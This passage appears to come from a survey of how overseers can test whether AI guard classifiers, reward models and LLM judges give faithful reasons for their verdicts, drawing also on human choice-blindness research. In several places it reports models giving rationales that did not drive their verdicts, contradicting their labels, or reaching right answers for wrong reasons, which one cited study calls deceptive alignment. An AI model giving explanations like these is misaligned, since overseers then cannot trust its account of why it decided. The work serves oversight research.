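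Rationales written after the answer (post-commitment explanations) helped only slightly in predicting verdicts on changed inputs. A stiff sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation, helped about three to five times as much. Most of that benefit disappeared when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the measured evidence in smoother language, so overseers who choose explanations for their readability may get less information.

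The large effect of chains of thought probably overstates what they reveal about the model. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage does not discuss the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is about when that office was founded. An observer can get the answer from this reasoning without learning anything about how the model decides. Most of the benefit also remained when GPT-5-mini predicted one model's answers from another model's reasoning. The Llama model's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2.

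The ranking also varies between experiments. On the yes-or-no questions in Hong and Roth's other study, rationales written after the answer helped model observers slightly more than chains of thought did. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, the Qwen models' printed explanations were more useful than their hidden reasoning, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. An operator therefore cannot pick a format from these results alone. But measured influence is worth trying where rationales written after the verdict add little. Measuring it requires running the system repeatedly on altered inputs, so it suits disputed cases better than routine ones.

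### Asking the system what would have changed its verdict

Someone who receives an unwelcome verdict often wants to know what would have changed it. A system can respond with a self-generated counterfactual, an edited version of the input that it predicts would have received the opposite verdict. A single definite prediction like this is easier to check than a general rationale.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) illustrates the check with a job application. Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a senior software position. The user then asked it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and the model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new session, the model accepted the edited résumé. The new session is necessary because the user's request for such an edit might itself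 lead the model to accept in the original conversation.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, since a differently worded request might have produced an edit that worked. A passed check shows only that the degree mattered for this candidate. Other changes might also have worked, and a much smaller one might have been enough.

### Valid edits and minimal edits

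Checking whether an edit is the smallest possible requires knowing the system's verdict on every nearby input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made this feasible in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by building three small datasets containing every combination of a few features. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, judged whether a person's income exceeded $50,000 from age and education (1,920 combinations), whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600), and whether a patient had heart disease (1,936).

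The researchers collected each model's verdict on every combination and so found its decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one verdict and those that get the other. They then asked the model for an edit to the input that would reverse each verdict. The models had printed only the verdict before this, so the edits are post-commitment explanations, although some of the models reason before they print.

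To measure the size of an edit, the researchers averaged the change in each of the p features as a share of that feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) · Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

In the income data, ages run from 17 to 96, so raising an age from 40 to 48 without changing education gives a distance of (8/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.05. An edit's excess distance is its distance minus that of the smallest edit that would have reversed the verdict. The table averages results across the seven models, and its excess distances cover only edits that reversed the verdict.

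| Dataset | Verdict reversed, any edit allowed | Verdict reversed, smallest edit requested | Excess distance, any edit allowed | Excess distance, smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 36.3% | 0.127 | 0.019 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.363 | 0.026 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.357 | 0.021 |

When the models could make any edit, nearly all their edits changed the verdict, but the edits were far larger than necessary. To raise a house's value above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the biggest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. o3 was right that such a house would be valued above $1.5 million, but the owner of an ordinary house couldn't learn from this how close their own house was to that threshold.

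When the researchers asked the models for the smallest edit that would change the verdict, most of the edits were too small to change it. A clinician who asked what blood pressure would have put a patient in the low-risk group would usually have received a wrong figure. The models found an exactly minimal edit in only 15% of cases. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the more capable models in the study were not clearly better at the task.

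Most of the failures are unlikely to come from a boundary that moves so much between runs that no edit could reliably cross it. The researchers tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on the income data by rewording the original question in 50 ways and sampling answers with the usual randomness. The model's verdicts varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 wordings. This check covered only one model on the simplest dataset.

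Difficulty with the distance formula does not explain these failures either. Given four houses, the three reasoning models picked the one nearest to a fifth at least 98% of the time. Thirty of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning passages suggested another cause. The model compared candidate edits correctly but treated the decision as another system's and never tried to predict its own answer. When the researchers told it to predict its own verdict on at least five candidates, its success rate on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

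### Self-edits in ordinary text

Edits to ordinary text appear to succeed much more often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. It then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its verdict and classified the edited text afresh.

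The share of edits that worked ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 96.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one, both on film reviews. The share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. An operator who wants a small, cheap guard to explain itself this way should therefore expect many of its edits to fail.

The high rates for large models are compatible with the results on tables of features, because the two studies measure the size of an edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained. In their sample prompt, a review that calls a film dull and predictable is edited to call it engaging and enjoyable, which changes few words but moves the review from one extreme to the other. Such an edit shows that the model responds to praise and criticism, but not how much criticism it takes to change the verdict.

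The same study tested whether a stated rationale leads to better edits. In one condition, the model first listed the words that had caused its verdict and then changed only words from that list. These edits matched the evidence marked by human annotators more closely than edits from the other prompts in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. But they reversed the verdict more often than edits from the plain request in only 11 combinations, and less often in the other nine, including both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. An edit based on the model's stated reasons can therefore look more sensible to a person but be a poorer guide to the model's behavior.

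### Informative reasons and wrong boundaries

A rationale can help an observer predict verdicts even when the system cannot identify the point at which its verdict would change. Suppose a judge fails any essay with more than six spelling mistakes. It fails one with 12 and gives spelling as the reason. An observer can then correctly predict that a version with one mistake will pass and a version with 20 will fail. But when asked for the smallest correction that would have been enough to pass, the judge suggests reducing the mistakes to ten, which is still too many.

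The two kinds of test require different levels of precision. In the simulation study, Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into broad bands, such as ages 25 to 54, so changing one feature often meant a large step. In the self-edit study, the income data listed ages in single years, and the model had to find the exact point where its verdict changed. An observer in a simulation test also has only two options and can combine the rationale with its own knowledge of the subject.

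Such failures are consistent with the average gain, since even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the observers' errors uncorrected. The gain also shrank for Qwen3-32B when the inputs in a pair could differ in more features. A rationale is therefore most useful for predicting verdicts on similar cases where the exact threshold does not matter.

An overseer can use a rationale to choose which changed version of a case to run, then rely on the result. Statements about thresholds need more caution. For example, a lender's system might draft a message telling a rejected applicant that an extra $2,000 of income would have secured the loan. The lender should run the application with the extra income before sending the message, because the applicant may act on the figure.

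### Randomness, wording and unnatural inputs

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. As in a cue test, a verdict may change by chance rather than because of the changed detail. Even removing a comma can alter an answer. Altered inputs may also be unnatural enough to cause odd behavior, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

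The objection about randomness has a measurable answer. No observer can reliably predict a coin toss, so randomness in a system's verdicts limits the gain that any rationale can achieve. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly on each counterfactual input. They then calculated the accuracy of an imaginary oracle that always predicts the model's most frequent answer. If a model answers "yes" to an input with probability p, the oracle is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). With A* as the average of this value over all the inputs, the largest possible gain is

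NSG_max = (A* − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The measured gain was 35.6% for Qwen3-32B, against a limit of 77.8%, and 34.9% for Gemma 3 27B, against a limit of 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest may come from poor explanations or from an observer failing to use good ones.

A different problem arises when a model describes its choice as arbitrary. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked the first case only because it had to pick something. That explanation may be faithful, but it cannot help anyone predict an individual answer. A tester can deal with this by running the system several times on each input and asking the observer to predict how often each verdict will occur.

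The evidence on wording is thinner. Three versions of the instructions to Qwen3-32B, tried on three datasets, gave gains between 26.3% and 29.9%, so the average did not depend much on the phrasing. The comma problem could still occur in an individual case. As a control, the tester can make a trivial change to each input and count how often the verdict changes. If trivial changes reverse 5% of verdicts and the changes under test reverse only 6%, the tester can learn little from the reversals about the details that changed.

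Pairing existing records largely avoids unnatural inputs, and the operator of a guard classifier can likewise pair logged prompts that differ in one or two respects. The test can still be useful when a model ignores its input. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a rationale attributes the verdict to certain words, and the verdict stays the same when those words are removed, this can be evidence that the rationale is unfaithful.

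## Getting usable reasons from guard classifiers and reward models

Most guards return only a label and most reward models return only a number, so an overseer often has no rationale to test. An operator who wants reasons can use a guard that highlights the words behind its label, one that writes a rationale on request, or one that reasons before it labels. The operator can also keep the existing system, edit its inputs, and compare the scores. Highlights and rationales can look convincing, so an overseer needs to know whether the guard produced them before or after its label and which tests they have passed.

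### Highlighted words

Islam and Surdeanu's small guard model, LEG, labels a prompt and marks the words that explain the label in a single pass. Two classifiers read the same internal representation of the prompt, one to choose the label and the other to mark words. Neither classifier uses the other's output, so the highlights cannot have caused the label, although both may depend on the same features of the text.

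LEG learned what to highlight from GPT-4o-mini. For each training prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini why the prompt was safe and also why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it accepted the true premise and rejected the false one, and then kept only the words that appeared in both. This removed many words that GPT-4o-mini would have cited to support either verdict. But the remaining words still reflect what GPT-4o-mini considered unsafe rather than how LEG decides.

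On AEGIS2.0, a set of prompts with safety labels, the largest LEG model's highlights matched the reference highlights with an F1 score of 79.6. F1 combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model marks. Two standard feature-attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, scored 45.9 and 31.7. Unlike LEG, they were not trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's choices, so their lower scores do not show that they are less faithful.

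A word-masking test is more informative. Islam and Surdeanu masked the highlighted words, starting with those that LEG marked most confidently, and ran the classifier again. The table shows the largest model's F1 for detecting unsafe prompts when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

| Highlighted words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
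| One | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| Two | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| Three | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

LEG's labels clearly depend on the words it highlights, but this dependence is much stronger for AEGIS2.0 prompts than for WildGuardMix prompts. On WildGuardMix, LEG still detected most unsafe prompts without the three words it had highlighted most strongly, perhaps because the evidence in those prompts is spread over more words. An overseer should therefore treat the highlights on WildGuardMix prompts as only part of the basis for a label.

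Any competent guard should show this drop, because masking "kill" in "How to kill someone?" removes the harmful request. A person who had never seen LEG could have picked that word. To find out whether the highlights reveal anything about this particular guard, a tester has to compare them with words that an outsider picks.

### Reasoning before the label

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard that reasons before it labels. It writes the best case that the prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, then a short deliberation comparing the two. It then names the winning case in one word and prints the label. If the label is "unsafe", it adds phrases copied from the prompt as evidence. The deliberation can affect the label, but the evidence phrases come after the label, so they are post-commitment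 explanations.

The one-word winner matched the final label in 99.5% of 200 test cases, so the verdict is almost always fixed by the time the winner is named. Two annotators found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in only about 85% of the same cases, and with the reference label in about 80%. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that about 86% of its labels would be right in a sample split equally between safe and unsafe prompts, as this one was. The labels therefore seem to be more accurate than the deliberations, which suggests that the labels also depend on something else.

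It is unclear how much the reasoning improves the labels. With ordinary training on AEGIS2.0, a guard without reasoning had an F1 of 83.9, and one that argued both sides had 77.8. Islam and colleagues attribute the lower score to the many reasoning tokens, which outweigh the one-word label in training. When they changed the training so that the label counted as a separate component, F1 rose to 87.1. But they did not apply the new training to a guard without reasoning, so some of the gain may not come from the reasoning. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard without reasoning.

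### Masking the evidence in one flagged prompt

The researchers tested ARBITER's evidence phrases by deleting them from the prompt, running the guard again and recording the probability of the "unsafe" label. The effect of a deletion is

drop = P(unsafe | original prompt) − P(unsafe | prompt without the phrases)

Suppose a user asks, "Tell me how to pick the lock on my neighbour's door while she is asleep." The guard flags the prompt and cites "pick the lock", "my neighbour's door" and "while she is asleep". The prompt is invented, but the probabilities below are ARBITER's averages on AEGIS2.0 after deleting one, two and three phrases.

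| Phrases deleted | Unsafe probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.99 | |
| "pick the lock" | 0.542 | 0.458 |
| Also "my neighbour's door" | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| Also "while she is asleep" | 0.217 | 0.783 |

Deleting the phrase about the lock nearly halves the probability, but if the operator blocks prompts at 0.5, the prompt is still blocked. An overseer who looked only at the label would conclude that the lock did not matter. The second deletion lets the prompt through. The third changes little, but the neighbour's being asleep may still matter, because the effect of each deletion depends on what has already been deleted. The overseer can check by deleting only that phrase from the original prompt.

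Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The overseer can delete a stretch of similar length that the guard did not cite, such as "Tell me how to". If the probability also falls to about 0.5, the broken sentences may be causing the drop. The overseer can also ask a colleague to choose three phrases without seeing the guard's choices. If deleting the colleague's phrases has the same effect, the guard's citations add nothing beyond what a careful reader could supply.

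ARBITER's phrases do not always account for the label. When the researchers trained and tested the guard on WildGuardMix, the label's average probability was still 0.561 after they deleted every cited phrase. They ran this test only on prompts that the guard had correctly flagged, so it provides no evidence about false alarms, where an overseer most needs to know which words caused the error.

### Reasoning rebuilt on request

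LR-GUARD is designed to avoid the delay of written reasoning. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained it to imitate ARBITER without writing out the reasoning. The software adds 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. The model processes them all in one pass, then prints its label and evidence phrases.

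LR-GUARD labels each prompt first. If someone asks for reasons, a second set of trained weights uses the stored activations to write a trace in the style of ARBITER's reasoning. The trace never affects the label. LR-GUARD took 0.061 seconds per prompt in batches of 50, or 0.145 seconds with a trace, and its F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine comparisons. An operator can therefore label everything quickly and request traces only for disputed cases.

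The rebuilt traces had an average cosine similarity of between 0.83 and 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, with the reasoning ARBITER wrote for the same prompts. A perfect score would mean that LR-GUARD can reproduce ARBITER's reasoning, even if it reached its own label in a completely different way. Two traces can also be similar because they discuss the same prompt in the same format, even if they reach opposite conclusions.

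One annotator read rebuilt traces for 100 prompts and judged that 84 kept the meaning of ARBITER's deliberation. The conclusions of 85 agreed with LR-GUARD's own label. For the other 15, an overseer who requested an explanation would have received a trace that did not support the label.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the 32 tokens affect the label. They replaced the activations at those positions with activations from another prompt of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The guard's confidence in the correct label generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite reference label, and rose on average when it had the same one. This is evidence that the tokens causally influence the label, which the similarity scores cannot provide.

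The same result raises a doubt about the traces. If the tokens held reasoning specific to one prompt, swapping in tokens from a different prompt should have made the guard less confident. Its confidence rose instead, so the tokens may mainly carry a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe", although the replacements all came from correctly classified prompts, which may explain part of the increase. The weights that generate the trace can also use the prompt, so they could produce a specific, sensible argument from the prompt and that signal alone. A tester could check this by swapping the tokens, requesting a trace, and seeing whether the stated reasons change along with the label.

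### Rationales that contradict the label

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) study cases where a guard writes a rationale and then gives a label that conflicts with it. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the label is "safe", so the harmful text gets through. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports allowing the text but the label is "unsafe".

To reduce both errors, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 training examples with their correct labels and had it write the rationales. They kept only rationales that a model-based evaluator rated highly for applying the safety policy and supporting the label. ConsisGuard writes its rationale before its label, but it learned from rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after being given the label. A further training stage adjusted the parts of the network most involved in writing the rationale and choosing the label,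 so that their activations resembled those from consistent examples.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, training raised average F1 on prompts from 69.9 to 81.6 and the average consistency rating from 8.02 to 9.39 out of 10. Without the last stage, which adjusts the network's activations, the figures were 81.1 and 9.11. The evidence that this stage improves consistency is weak, because the same untrained model scored 8.02 in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, a larger gap than the 0.28 points the stage appears to add. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, produced a higher consistency rating than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but a slightly lower F1 (80.7).

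A guard that settled on its label early could write a rationale to fit, so a high rating for the rationale is not evidence that it is faithful. A contradiction between the rationale and the label is more useful to an overseer than agreement, because it shows without further runs that something went wrong. The overseer should send such cases to a person instead of automatically trusting the rationale, since ARBITER's labels appear to be right more often than its deliberations.

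An operator also has to check whether each guard writes its reasons before or after its verdict, because published descriptions are sometimes wrong. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that predicts the label first, then the categories of harm, and then writes a critique. The operator can leave out the critique without changing the label. Wang and colleagues, however, cite ThinkGuard as a guard that writes its rationale before its decision.

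ThinkGuard suggests that learning to explain can improve a guard's labels. Its average F1 on four benchmarks was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the same base model trained on labels alone. Because the explanation comes after the label, the gain must have come through training, as YuFeng-XGuard argues for its own guard. F1 rose from 56.0 to 63.5 on ToxicChat but fell from 83.7 to 82.3 on BeaverTails, which supplied the training examples.

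### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have recorded a preference, and interpret the difference between two scores as a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Overseers can't tell from a reward model's numerical score why it prefers a response, or whether it learned from corrupted preference labels. A generative reward model writes text, so it can give reasons with its verdict, as an LLM judge does.

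Those reasons are open to comparison with the reasons people gave. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, propose a measure called rationale consistency. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the reasons that human reviewers wrote for a preference into separate, specific points and drops vague remarks. The benchmark keeps pairs of responses with three to seven points.
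2. The model under test lists its five main reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model rates from 0 to 1 how fully each human point appears among the model's reasons.
4. The software matches each human point with at most one of the model's reasons, and each reason with at most one point, so that the total rating is as high as possible.

The score for a pair is S / n, where S is the pair's total and n is the number of human points. Rationale consistency is the average score over all pairs. A model that gives only five reasons can score at most 5/7 on a pair with seven human points.

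In one case, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Reviewers preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons covered three of the reviewers' four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini's covered none. o3-mini's reasons were B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", with no check of the actual length.

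The same gap appeared across the benchmark of 1,000 pairs. The two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also came close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but scored substantially lower on consistency. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. These scores depend little on which model does the matching, since two different evaluators produced almost identical results.

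Wang and colleagues describe models like o3-mini as deceptively aligned, meaning they reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Their measure cannot establish this, because it compares a model's stated reasons with human ones, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. If o3-mini did choose B for its emoji and its heading, its rationale was faithful, and the overseer could correctly learn from it that the model's method was poor. A model that chose B for its emoji but listed the reviewers' four points would score 100%. Low consistency is therefore a reason to examine a judge more closely, but a high score does not show that the judge's stated reasons are faithful.

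### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

The same team trained generative reward models in two ways. In one, the model earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the human preference. In the other, the reward was the product of two numbers:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (score for matching human reasons)

The second number is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. A verdict gets no credit if it is wrong or has no matching reasons.

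| Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, main benchmark | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picked the winner first and then praised it. That is plausible, but the model might also have compared both responses before deciding and then written up only the winner's strengths, because nothing rewarded it for writing more. Either process could produce one-sided praise. Cutting off or replacing the reasons would help to distinguish them.

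Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts made the verdicts more accurate. The larger of two Qwen3 models rose from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench. When the researchers used these models to train another language model, it scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict-only reward. The gains in accuracy suggest that the training taught the models to check responses more carefully. But it also taught them which reasons earn a reward, and in creative writing, which the training data did not cover, consistency improved by only 1.4 percentage points over the untrained model.

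The team also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted them, even though it had written the reasons first. An operator who trains a judge to write better reasons therefore has to keep checking that the verdicts follow from them.

### Comparing scores on edited responses

A scalar reward model gives no reasons to compare with people's, but an operator can find out what changes its score by editing the responses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues describe a method in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024). A language model rewrites the responses to change one quality at a time, such as length or politeness, and the reward model scores the new versions. Comparing the edits that reverse the preference with those that don't shows which qualities the preference depends on.

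In a hypothetical example, a reward model gives 2.1 to response A, which is long, and 1.4 to response B, which is short and contains a factual error.

| Version | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 2.1 | 1.4 | 67% |
| B with its error corrected | 2.1 | 1.5 | 65% |
| A cut to the length of B, with the same facts | 1.2 | 1.4 | 45% |

Suppose a reward model prefers response A to response B, which contains an error. Correcting the error hardly affects the preference, but shortening A reverses it. If an LLM judge had defended the original verdict by citing B's error, its argument would have been reasonable but would not have explained why this reward model preferred A. The operator should repeat the edits on many pairs before concluding that the model favours longer responses, because shortening one response may also have changed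 its tone or removed a useful example.

The operator should also compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt leaves all the differences unchanged:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Training a reward model on preferences does not fix the overall level of its scores, so a response that scores 2.1 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 1.4 on another.

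## Reasons given by human reviewers, and the swapped-choice test

Developers who train reward models on human preferences, or who compare a model's reasons with those of human reviewers, assume that people can say what they chose and why. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and found that people often name the wrong causes for their choices and sometimes explain choices they never made.

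### Reasons inferred after a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

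The researchers concluded that people explain a choice by inferring a cause from general ideas about what influences such choices, not by observing what caused it. Another of their experiments shows this more directly. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it believed it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the researchers learned nothing from the readers' reports that an outsider could not have guessed.

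On this account, people give accurate reasons when the true cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. A reviewer who rejects an answer because of a glaring factual error will probably say so, but one who prefers an answer because it came second on the screen probably won't mention the order.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their experiments. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues in reply that sceptical readings of the stockings study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. Even if that is right, an overseer who wants to know what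 influenced a verdict cannot learn it from a report that leaves out position.

Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) makes a similar argument about moral judgment, which is closer to the work of labelling content as safe or unsafe. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately call this wrong and then look for reasons. Some mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and others mention emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many eventually admit that they cannot explain their judgment but are still sure of it. Haidt proposes that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that reasoning follows when someone asks for a justification.

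The story works like a counterfactual input because it removes the harms that people usually cite. The verdict stays the same, so those harms were not necessary for it. But people may have had another reason, such as a rule against incest that does not depend on harm. Haidt presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and he allows that reasoning sometimes produces a judgment. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine questions whether private reasoning only justifies intuitions. An overseer can test an individual case without settling this general dispute. If a reviewer labels a prompt unsafe because it names a real person, the overseer can ask for a verdict on the same prompt without the name.

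### Photographs swapped by sleight of hand

The stockings study shows that position influenced a group of people, but not which of them it influenced. Researchers at Lund University found a way to study individuals. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) describe this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. They use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose.

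Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants showed signs of noticing at the time in only 46 of the 354 swaps analysed, or 13%. Including swaps they identified in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed such a swap.

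Raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of real ones. Some explanations fitted only the photograph in the participant's hand. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might give dark hair as the reason. These are clear cases of confabulation, in which a person gives false reasons, apparently without meaning to deceive. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Those participants did not object to the swap, but their explanations still contained information about their real choice.

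Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate when they explain choices that were not swapped. The similarity between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices does not establish this, because true and false explanations can be equally confident and detailed. An overseer therefore cannot use confidence or detail to tell them apart, and has to compare what the explanation describes with the recorded choice.

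### People who notice but say nothing

The low detection rates depend on participants reporting the swaps they notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many notice a swap and keep quiet. They ran the test on a computer with eight swaps per person and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the affected pairs.

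| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

The researchers count all 135 of the later identifications as swaps that people had noticed without reporting. This is more convincing for the colour photographs, where participants wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped. With faces they wrongly picked about 9%, so guessing could account for some of the 20 identifications. Participants could also have worked out the swaps afterwards, by remembering which picture in a pair they preferred and which one they had explained. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they said anything. That fits silent noticing, although an earlier eye-tracking study attributed a similar result to mental effort without awareness.

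In the experiment with colour photographs, ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the mismatches were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Others had assumed that they pressed the wrong key. People who give reasons like these know the reasons are made up, and could have corrected the record if anyone had offered an easy way to do so.

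Detection rates also vary with the people and materials. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at the time and reported more than half of them afterwards. Children who chose between toys noticed half or more at the time. No single rate applies to reviewers of AI output, so researchers have to test those reviewers on that work.

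### Swapped preferences between AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a swapped-choice test with 50 crowd workers. Each worker compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences between chatbot responses. After ten of the choices, the worker saw one response under a heading that said they had selected it, and had to write why it was better. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

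Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. Wu sorted the 200 justifications by the response they described.

| What the worker wrote | Justifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that match the response they originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that match the response swapped in | 42 | 21% |
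| Remarks too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One worker compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. That answer was then swapped for the other, which described Lucifer as itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The worker praised the swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness. Some remarks were vague, such as "Good response. I like it", which would fit almost any label.

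The 69 justifications that matched the original choice are the most useful to an overseer, because they preserve information about the choice that a wrong label loses. One worker wrote that the response went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the response the worker had chosen but not of the one on the screen. If a software fault had recorded the swapped response as the worker's preference in all 200 cases, the workers' objections would have exposed 18 of the wrong labels. Someone who compared each justification with both responses could have found another 69, for a total of 87, or 43.5%.

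Wu cites a real example of such a fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, which is a widely used set of rated responses. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

The figure of 69 may be too high. Language models did the sorting, with a manual check afterward, and deciding which of two texts a short remark describes is harder than spotting an objection. Two answers to the same question often share content, so a remark about one can match the other by accident. Applying the same sorting to justifications of choices that were not swapped would show how often this happens, but Wu does not report such a control. A match also shows only which response the worker was describing. The justification may still be unfaithful, because the worker may have preferred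 that response for some other reason.

Workers did not object to 91% of the swaps, so a reviewer's failure to object to a record does not confirm that it is correct. This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the workers' original choices were real and were swapped only afterwards. Fewer swaps might go unchallenged on professional platforms, which often keep both responses on the screen.

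Some of the workers evidently noticed more than they reported. About 40% showed awareness of the swaps at some point, and nine described them in a questionnaire after objecting to none. Wu argues that silent noticing makes no difference to training, because the label is still wrong. But it matters for the design of the review form, since a button marked "this is not the response I chose" could recover labels, though only from workers who noticed the swap.

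### Telling a model that it chose the other response

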